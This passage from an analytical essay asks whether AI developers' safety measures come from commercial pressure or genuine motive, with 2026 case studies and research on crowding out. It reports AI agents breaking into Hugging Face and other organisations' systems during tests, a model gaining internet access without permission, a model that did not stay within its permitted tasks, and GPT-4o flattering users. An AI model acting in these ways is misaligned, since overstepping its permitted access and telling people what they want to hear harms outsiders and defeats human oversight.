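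Five promises by two companies are too few to fully separate the effects of cost, visibility and motive. A fair test of whether motive matters would compare Anthropic's pause pledge with an equally expensive promise that a developer made purely for profit. Such a promise is hard to find, because a developer that cares only about profit would not knowingly promise to give up more than it expected to gain.

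## Safety practices with commercial support at AI developers

Even a developer that cares only about profit has good reason to protect the children who use its chatbot. When a chat harms a child, the parents can often find the chat on the child's phone, so they know which company to sue. Politicians from both major US parties and newspapers also take up such cases quickly.

### The lawsuits over teenagers

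Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Each company published a list of safety improvements on the day it was sued. The table lists the main measures and the pressure that came just before them.

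| Measure | Pressure shortly before | Sign of an earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers, 12 December 2024 | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier | It had promised changes for minors in October, on the day Garcia sued |
| OpenAI launches parental controls, 29 September 2025 | The Raines had sued five weeks earlier | OpenAI said the work was already under way |
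| Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s, 29 October 2025 | More lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a Senate bill | None known |
| OpenAI begins estimating users' ages, January 2026 | Seven more lawsuits in November 2025 | Altman had announced it in September 2025, on the day of a Senate hearing |

The lawsuits almost certainly affected the timing, but what the companies would have done without them is less clear. OpenAI was already working on the problem three weeks before the Raines sued, when it added reminders to take breaks and promised to respond better to users in distress. Its claim that parental controls were under way may also be true, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to say so once it faced a lawsuit.

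Character.AI's ban is the clearest case of a measure forced by outside pressure. The company had spent a year building a service for teenagers, so it probably had not planned to exclude them. During that year, a judge let Garcia's case go ahead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information from seven chatbot companies, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before Character.AI announced the ban, senators proposed forbidding AI companions for minors. By contrast, Anthropic's terms already required Claude users to be at least 18, though no lawsuit had forced it to set that rule. The rule cost Anthropic little because it earns most of its money from businesses.

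The companies gave mostly moral reasons. Altman wrote that OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. If OpenAI introduced parental controls because of the lawsuits, its motive was strategic even though its stated reason was altruistic.

The measures were also fairly cheap. Character.AI's chief executive said roughly a tenth of its users were minors. OpenAI might even gain from estimating ages, because identifying children would let it loosen ChatGPT's restrictions for everyone else. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, but the company later postponed the launch.

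Parents can enforce these measures by suing, and California's law has given them more grounds to do so since January 2026. The law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide and to remind known minors to take breaks. Character.AI settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 and did not reopen its chats to minors. This is some evidence that such measures last, although the new law and the threat of further claims make it hard to attribute the decision to the company's own motives.

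A measure can also stay in place without protecting many children. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, got round OpenAI's parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Estimating users' ages from how they use the chatbot partly addresses this problem. But a company that mainly wants a defence in court may be satisfied with controls that a determined teenager can avoid.

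### A chatbot that flattered its users

Trying to please customers can make a product less safe. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised poor ideas, fed users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the mistake a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

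Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its replies and adjusting it to produce more of those that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It concluded that the addition had weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how a small change can have this effect. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of $w$ and quality the rest, the flattering reply wins when

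$$0.6(1-w)+0.9w > 0.8(1-w)+0.5w,$$

that is, when $w$ is above one third. Below that weight the model learns to be frank, and just above it the model learns to flatter.

A few expert testers told OpenAI that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it did well on standard tests and early users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for flattery. The company released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

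Within two days users were posting examples of absurd praise, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version. OpenAI had caused the problem by trying to please users, and it corrected the problem for the same reason as soon as the flattery became embarrassing. But customers have much less reason to complain about milder flattery that they enjoy.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It also made GPT-5 warmer. By the time OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, keeping the model had become expensive and earned very little. Several families had blamed it in lawsuits, and by the company's count, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day.

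### Sexualised images at xAI

Customers had no reason to press for a fix to the next failure, because it hurt other people. In late December 2025, xAI made it easy for users of the social network X to alter photographs others had posted, using its chatbot, Grok. Many users asked Grok to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

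xAI had chosen to be more permissive than its rivals. Its image generator had offered a "spicy" setting since August 2025. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that the company had loosened its rules on sexual content while trying to raise the time people spent with Grok. The women in the photographs paid the cost of that policy, and most of them were not xAI's customers.

xAI's first response, on 9 January 2026, was to restrict image requests on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and on 14 January California's attorney general opened another. Later that day X said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to put real people in revealing clothing. The European Commission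 began its own inquiry on 26 January.

xAI thus had a financial reason to protect the victims only after governments made the images costly to the company. It took about three weeks to restrict the feature, which its users liked, while OpenAI began withdrawing a model that annoyed its users after three days.

The fix was also most thorough where outsiders could see it. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the images in large numbers, but in private tests with photographs of Reuters reporters, Grok still made sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests. In a second round later in January, it did so for 29 of 43. The reporters had often told Grok that the people shown did not consent.

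### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI then paused part of its training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause as a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

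Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, strengthened its security, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

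| Company | What it stopped | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training for two weeks in August, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training, for several weeks in the summer | Its own three incidents | New models on sale from 22 September |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models in late September | Unauthorised internet access | Resumed 1 October |
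| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests, it did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model, due in November | Better security and alignment | Due in January 2027 at the earliest |

The September pause lasted eleven days at most, but it was still a competitive disadvantage because rivals kept working. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of the pause.

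OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times reports that the non-profits had not verified the fixes.

Commercial motives are enough to explain the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Few businesses would pay for an agent that goes beyond its instructions, especially weeks after another of the company's agents had broken into someone else's computers. The pauses in training are harder to explain this way, because customers gain nothing directly when a developer trains its next model more carefully.

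### Conscience or lawyers

Fear of liability and regulation would have been enough to produce OpenAI's pauses, because a second accident would look much worse if the company had changed nothing. The victim had noticed the attack, and OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. By October the FTC was investigating the whole industry (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). OpenAI's agents had also got into an Australian government health website. On 10 November, Australia announced that it would legislate for mandatory safety rules with "significant penalties". It published a review of the incident the same day and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)).

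The pauses are weak evidence of motive, because leaders protecting the company and leaders frightened for the public would both have paused. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50 percent chance that OpenAI's leaders would have paused even without any threat to the company. If the chance of a pause after such a public attack is 95 percent for leaders of that kind and 80 percent for others, seeing the pause raises the observer's estimate only to 54 percent.

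A pause over an equally serious fault that no outsider could have discovered would be far better evidence that the leaders would act without a threat. If such leaders have an 80 percent chance of pausing in that case and others have a 10 percent chance, the observer's confidence rises to 89 percent. Meeting minutes would also help, particularly if they showed whether the leaders used the lawyers' estimates or the researchers' findings to set the date for resuming. A pause that continued after regulators had lost interest would be useful evidence too. Embedded evaluators could in principle see some of this, but they do not normally publish minutes.

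Anthropic's delay of its next model comes closer to the useful case. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*; Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Constantin quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial". More than 100 staff were moving to safety work, while smaller research projects continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that it could last longer if security was not good enough by January.

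*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could confirm the new one. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors and gave protection against theft as the reason. In November the company presented the delay to the public as leadership on safety. Because a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

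Preventing theft serves both motives, since a stolen model could help criminals as well as rivals. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay and infers that investors did not see the delay as a cost. That doesn't follow. Investors had known about a delay for a month, so the price before the essay should already have reflected it. An index provider also added the shares that day, which required some funds to buy them.

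### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, partly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought researchers could use the time gained to learn from more capable models.

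His plan had three parts. Each developer would give outside evaluators access like an employee's to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did.

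Under the plan, evaluators could tell each company whether the others had slowed down, which deals with the central difficulty of the earlier pause pledges. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support.

Altman promised the same access for evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this commits him to nothing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

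Alberto also notes that people's explanations of the essay ranged from marketing before Anthropic's share sale to worry that did not go far enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A common limit keeps rivals from catching up, so a leader has a strategic reason to favour one. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but argued that the public should not have to depend on it and that governments, not companies, should set the pace.

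*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how Anthropic uses commercial pressure to spread safe practices. When a recruit says that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If so, an altruistic firm can give its rivals a strategic motive to invest in safety by competing with them for staff.

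He relies on his own experience and gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. That would mislead other employers about what recruits value.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His largest example is Mythos, a model the company held back from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that lead Anthropic would have kept anyway.

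### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies each expect to invest at least \$1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reported that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, was another evaluator.

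In the same update, Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR seems to fit that description better than Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two have run a joint business since December 2025. Accenture therefore has the same temptation to be lenient as the garages in New York. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no embedded evaluator should have other significant business with the company it assesses.

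On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House accord, which is less demanding than Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz later thought that both companies were letting evaluators in but had found it costly and inconvenient to protect their trade secrets.

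Access had caused friction even before the agreements. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If staff fear for their jobs, evaluators will learn less from them, even with permission to question them.

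Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the group signed with OpenAI, warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then publicly try to confirm or refute. A company that had to withdraw a published claim would lose credibility with customers and regulators, so this could give even a purely strategic developer a reason to heed evaluators' findings.

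### A standards body and a White House accord

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test advanced models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry pays for and the government supervises. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began discussing an industry standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea.

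Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that the companies first wanted federal oversight. By late September they were planning to go ahead without it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Without the government, the body would lack the backing of a regulator, which gave the nuclear industry's inspectors much of their influence, and Meta could stay out.

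Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Large developers can spread the cost of extensive testing over far more sales than Cohere can. A strict standard could therefore benefit the public and also be profitable for the companies that write it. Its profitability would make the standard more likely to last, but would also increase the risk that it is unfair.

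The White House accord, which the six companies signed on 29 September, is a page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises its four layers: internal controls on models during training and use, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it self-policing.

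Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. By then the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. The auditors could therefore start work before the companies have settled the standards the auditors are supposed to check.

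The day after that meeting, the major developers gathered in Britain, where the Ditchley Foundation published principles for responsible AI (Associated Press, *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles*, 2026). None of these arrangements yet requires a company to slow down. In his second essay, Amodei asks Congress to impose such a requirement. Tech Trenches reports that he wants every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which does not apply to safety work.

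Amodei also wants any new law to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation "as a complete solution". A developer with purely strategic motives might ask for the 60-day rule, since it would bind rivals too, but would be more likely to ask for protection from lawsuits in return. His position on liability is therefore somewhat better evidence of altruism than his call for a common speed limit, although supporting liability in an essay has few consequences for Anthropic until Congress votes on it.

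## Whether the motive matters if the practice is the same

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the philosopher Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because overcharging would be bad for business. Kant held that the shopkeeper does what duty requires, but his fairness has no moral worth because he does not act from duty.

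The same questions apply to an AI developer that runs the weapons filter only because customers want it: whether running the filter is right, whether the developer deserves credit for it, and whether other people should rely on the developer. People who say motives are irrelevant usually mean that running the filter is right either way, and those who disagree may be thinking about credit or reliance, so the two views may be compatible.

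The case for looking only at results is strongest when we judge the act. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that a man who saves another from drowning does right whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment, though his motive affects what we should think of him. Similarly, the filter prevents the same harm $h$ whatever weight $\delta$ its owner gives to that harm, and it can save a person from a pathogen even if the developer wanted to please a bank.

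It is harder to decide whether someone deserves credit when their motives are mixed. Course notes from Pomona College contrast two readings of Kant on this point. Henson takes him to mean that an action has moral worth only if duty is the agent's sole motive. Barbara Herman disagrees, holding that an action has moral worth if the agent does it out of an interest in doing right, so that its rightness is no accident. On her reading, a founder who installs the filter because it is right can deserve credit even if she is glad that it also wins customers.

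Kant also thought that conduct that merely happens to agree with morality is unreliable, because a non-moral motive will sometimes produce right actions and often wrong ones. The shopkeeper is fair because customers would go elsewhere if he cheated them. If his were the only shop for miles, or the child could never find out the usual price, he would no longer have that reason to treat the child fairly. This is a prediction about behaviour, so even someone who cares only about results has reason to take it seriously.

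### Two developers with the same filter

Suppose developers A and B run identical weapons filters. Each filter costs 10 million dollars a year and brings in 12 million from customers, such as hospitals and banks, that require one. A gives no weight to protecting outsiders. B values that protection at 11 million a year, so it would run the filter even if it earned nothing from it. An auditor who tested both filters today would find no difference.

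| What changes | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Customers stop asking for the filter | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Staff find a flaw that no outsider could detect or trace | Leaves the flaw | Fixes it if the harm to outsiders is large enough |
| A new chief executive cares only about profit | Keeps the filter | Keeps it, but now only while it pays |
| A stricter filter would save more lives but lose customers | Rejects it | Adopts it if the extra protection is worth the lost sales |

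Next year's results count too, so anyone who judges developers by their effects has reason to prefer B. How strong that reason is depends on how much of a developer's conduct outsiders can check. Suppose each developer makes 100 safety decisions a year, and both get right the 90 that outsiders can check. Of the other ten, A gets two right and B gets eight, for totals of 92 and 98. If inspectors could also check five of those ten, the totals would be 96 and 99, and the gap would shrink from six to three.

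These totals give every decision equal weight, but one hidden decision about whether to keep training a model that has started to evade its controls could matter more than all the others combined.

Motive is therefore most useful for predicting what a developer does in private, where outsiders have the least evidence of what the motive is. They may know that either A or B runs a company without knowing which. B can surprise them, for instance by refusing to pause while a reckless rival carries on, whereas A responds predictably to contracts, fines and insurance premiums. A regulator with good inspectors and large penalties might find A easier to govern. If the regulator lacked these, the public would have to rely on the developer being B and on B having sound judgement.

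### Whose approval a developer needs

Developers seek approval from audiences that apply different standards. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy, which an organisation has, broadly, when people regard its conduct as proper. It has pragmatic legitimacy with people who think it serves their interests, and moral legitimacy with people who think it does the right thing, whether or not they benefit. It has cognitive legitimacy when people understand it so readily that they take it for granted.

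A hospital that approves of a developer because the developer's chatbot gives safe advice grants it pragmatic legitimacy. A citizen who has never used the chatbot, but is glad that it won't help anyone make a pathogen, grants the developer moral legitimacy. A developer with purely strategic motives can have both kinds, because legitimacy depends on what people believe about the developer.

A change in the developer's motive, or a discovery about it, matters less to the hospital than to the citizen. The hospital already assumes that the developer wants its money, and will remain a customer as long as the advice is safe. The citizen may still want the filter after learning that the developer runs it only because customers want it, but has less reason to believe the developer's other moral claims. Customers and citizens can also want opposite things. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon,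 the limits that some people approved of on moral grounds made the product less useful to the Pentagon.

The motive could become almost irrelevant if a safety practice gained cognitive legitimacy, meaning that people took it for granted. People rarely ask whether a company has its accounts audited out of honesty or fear of the law, because they expect every large company to do it. If testing models for knowledge of weapons became equally routine, a developer that stopped would have to explain why to customers, staff and investors, even if it had never cared about the tests.

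### When a company admits that good works pay

A developer that wants moral approval might think it should keep quiet about the commercial benefits of safety. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested this idea in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003). They asked 160 students at a US West Coast university to judge unnamed companies that supported a good cause and sold baby food, software, sports clothing or health insurance.

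In one scenario described in *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003), a software company encourages and pays its employees to tutor people who can't use computers. In one version the company says only that it hopes to ease a major social problem. In another it adds that it hopes to expand the market for its software. The students said why they thought the company had started the programme and rated the company on a seven-point scale for qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity.

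When the company's self-interest was easy to see, students rated the company lower if it mentioned only the public benefit. Admitting the commercial benefit did not appear to hurt its ratings. Grier told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *The Perception of Deception*, that consumers became sceptical because they thought the company was deceiving them, not because it was doing good works. However, students who had not noticed the self-interest for themselves gave lower ratings to companies that pointed it out.

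Customers also distinguish between kinds of self-interest. In *Building Corporate Associations* (2006), Pam Scholder Ellen, Deborah Webb and Lois Mohr found that people thought a company might support a cause because it believed in the cause, wanted to attract and keep customers, was giving in to pressure from stakeholders such as employees and shareholders, or wanted to exploit the cause, for instance to get publicity. People responded well when they thought the company believed in the cause or wanted customers, and badly when they thought it was yielding to pressure or exploiting the cause.

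A developer that protects children only after parents have sued it may therefore get little credit, even if the protection works. That seems fair as a judgement of the developer. But if companies expect no credit for acting under pressure, they have another reason to claim they had planned the measure all along, as OpenAI did with its parental controls.

Both studies suggest that AI developers lose little by being open about commercial motives, since the commercial interests of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars are already obvious to most people. The studies are weaker evidence about regulators and business buyers, who have more time and expertise than someone reading a short description of an imaginary company. The ratings also measure how sincere a company seems, not whether it is sincere. A purely strategic developer that knew of this research would admit its commercial motives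 too, so the admission does little to help outsiders tell A from B.

### Safety rules and cheaper rivals

Friedman thought that companies presented ordinary self-interest as social responsibility. Some critics of the large AI developers make the more serious charge that the companies talk about safety to get rules that will keep out cheaper rivals.

JD Vance, the American vice president, said at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. Harrison (2025) agreed in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, and argued that each large company's position on safety followed from its investments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had put billions of dollars into closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, so they favoured control.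 Meta gave its Llama models away and mainly wanted to improve its own products, so it favoured openness.

The best argument for the charge is that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose a law requires tests that cost every developer \$100 million a year. A company with revenue of \$50 billion spends 0.2 percent of it on the tests, while one with revenue of \$400 million spends 25 percent. If enough small rivals gave up that the large company earned an extra \$300 million a year, it would still gain \$200 million after paying for the tests, even if they never found a danger. A purely strategic company would lobby for such a law in the name of safety.

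The timing also gives critics grounds for suspicion. These rivals offer open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the cheapest come from China. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed American models. OpenAI and Anthropic were already warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models in July. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called it "very suspicious timing" to ask for slower development just as these models were undercutting American prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel".

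But a self-interested argument can still be true. An argument about the risks of open-weight models, for example, is equally sound whether OpenAI or an academic makes it. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals of dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall the copies. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that removing refusals lets a model answer requests it would have turned down, though it doesn't make the model more capable. She doubted that the benefits to security researchers outweighed the potential for misuse.

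The critics accept that motives are mixed. Von Thun thinks that people at the companies are often very sincere in their views on safety, and Loke believes that they have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Harrison has an interest too, as a partner at Contrary, an investment firm that backs young companies. If self-interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit his as well as the developers'.

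A company's warning can still be poor evidence. If a developer would warn about open-weight models whether or not they were dangerous, the warning should leave a listener as worried as before. Suppose instead that the developer is 90 percent likely to warn if the danger is real and 60 percent likely if it is not. A listener who thought the danger was 50 percent likely should then raise that estimate to 60 percent. The developer's interest gives the listener a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to gain, but it doesn't make the danger less likely in either case.

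Developers may be right that people misuse modified models and still propose an unfair rule, such as one requiring tests that only the largest companies can afford. It therefore helps to ask whether a different rule would protect the public equally well and cost small firms less. For example, a law could exempt models below a certain level of capability, or a government could pay for the tests. A large developer that supported such changes would give up the advantage its critics accuse it of seeking.

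Von Thun would rather have public authorities set the rules. He points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Rules like these bind the American companies as well. A rule aimed only at Chinese or open-weight models would be harder to defend on safety grounds, since OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face.

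### Whether paying for safety weakens the duty

Even correct commercial arguments for safety might do harm inside a company. If managers come to see a safeguard as a way to make money, they may stop seeing it as something they owe to other people. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out, and the best-known evidence for it comes from Israeli day-care centres.

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The fine ended at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week,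 calculated from the individual centres' figures.

| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine was supposed to make parents more punctual, but late collections doubled and stayed high after it ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. The first is that parents may have learned from the fine that they faced nothing worse than a small charge for being late. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they might have feared that the centre would exclude a child whose parents were late too often. They still knew the consequence was mild after the fine ended. The second is that parents may have stopped seeing the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse and started seeing it as a service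 they could buy, a view they kept when the price fell to zero.

The explanations imply different risks for AI. If parents were learning from the fine what the consequences were, the risk comes from small penalties. If a regulator fined a developer \$1 million for ignoring its own safety framework, the whole industry might learn that breaking such promises is cheap. If the fine instead changed what parents thought they owed the teacher, the risk extends to any argument that puts a price on safety, including an internal memo about how much the weapons filter saves in legal costs.

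Crowding out could do damage even when the commercial argument works at first. Suppose managers keep a safeguard that costs 10 million dollars a year only because they value the protection of outsiders at 11 million. A colleague then convinces them that the safeguard also brings in 8 million, but thinking about it commercially lowers the value they place on protecting outsiders to 5 million. The total rises from 11 to 13 million, so the safeguard looks more secure. If the commercial benefit later disappears, only 5 million remains, and they drop a safeguard they would have kept if nobody had made the commercial argument.

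It is doubtful that people generally behave this way. *Is a fine still a price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) used online surveys to test a version of the day-care case and another case about declaring income for tax. Fines made participants more compliant, and they returned to their original behaviour once the fines ended. There was very little sign that fines had crowded out social motives. Participants were describing what they would do in an imaginary situation, which may differ from what parents actually do, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on a study of ten day-care centres.

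The comparison with AI developers is also loose. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would deter lateness, and a lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer. Unlike AI developers, the parents who came late were not competing with one another. The study supports a narrower concern about replacing a vague but serious obligation with a small, fixed charge.

### Making the case to managers

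Two studies of managers come closer to the decisions developers make. Hafenbrädl and Waeger (2017) asked in *Ideology and the Micro-Foundations of CSR* why executives who believe that responsible conduct pays do not do more of it. Their main explanation is what they call fair market ideology, the belief that the market economy is fair and legitimate.

According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Hafenbrädl and Waeger first had 47 executives play a game in which they predicted companies' financial results from their social performance. Executives who believed more strongly that markets were fair expected responsible companies to do better financially. Two further studies indicated that the belief in fair markets caused this expectation. In the last study, of 105 managers and executives, those who held this belief more strongly again believed more in the business case for corporate social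 responsibility (CSR), but they felt less moral outrage about the problems CSR is meant to address. The two effects cancelled out, so these managers were no more willing than others to invest in CSR.

IESE Insight's *Social responsibility*, a summary from the business school where Hafenbrädl teaches, quotes the conclusion that executives lack "moral emotions" rather than belief in the business case. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* infers that trying to convince leaders that CSR pays may be a waste of time. That inference is too strong, because if belief in the business case and weaker outrage cancel each other out, the belief must raise managers' willingness to invest about as much as the weaker outrage lowers it. A manager with both the belief and the outrage should be the most willing to invest.

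The study also doesn't show that hearing a commercial argument makes anyone less moral. The managers' fair market ideology influenced both their belief that CSR pays and their lack of outrage, so one need not have caused the other. The study suggests that an executive at an AI developer who readily agrees that safety is good for business may not feel strongly about the people at risk. The researchers link fair market ideology to training in business, economics and law, so it may be less common at developers run by scientists.

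Employees who want their company to support a cause usually expect an economic argument to work best. Slides by the management scholar David Mayer, published by Ethical Systems (2016), describe a "moral muteness" in which managers and employees tend not to mention morality when they try to influence each other. In *The money or the morals?*, Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019) used three surveys and one experiment to test whether this silence was wise.

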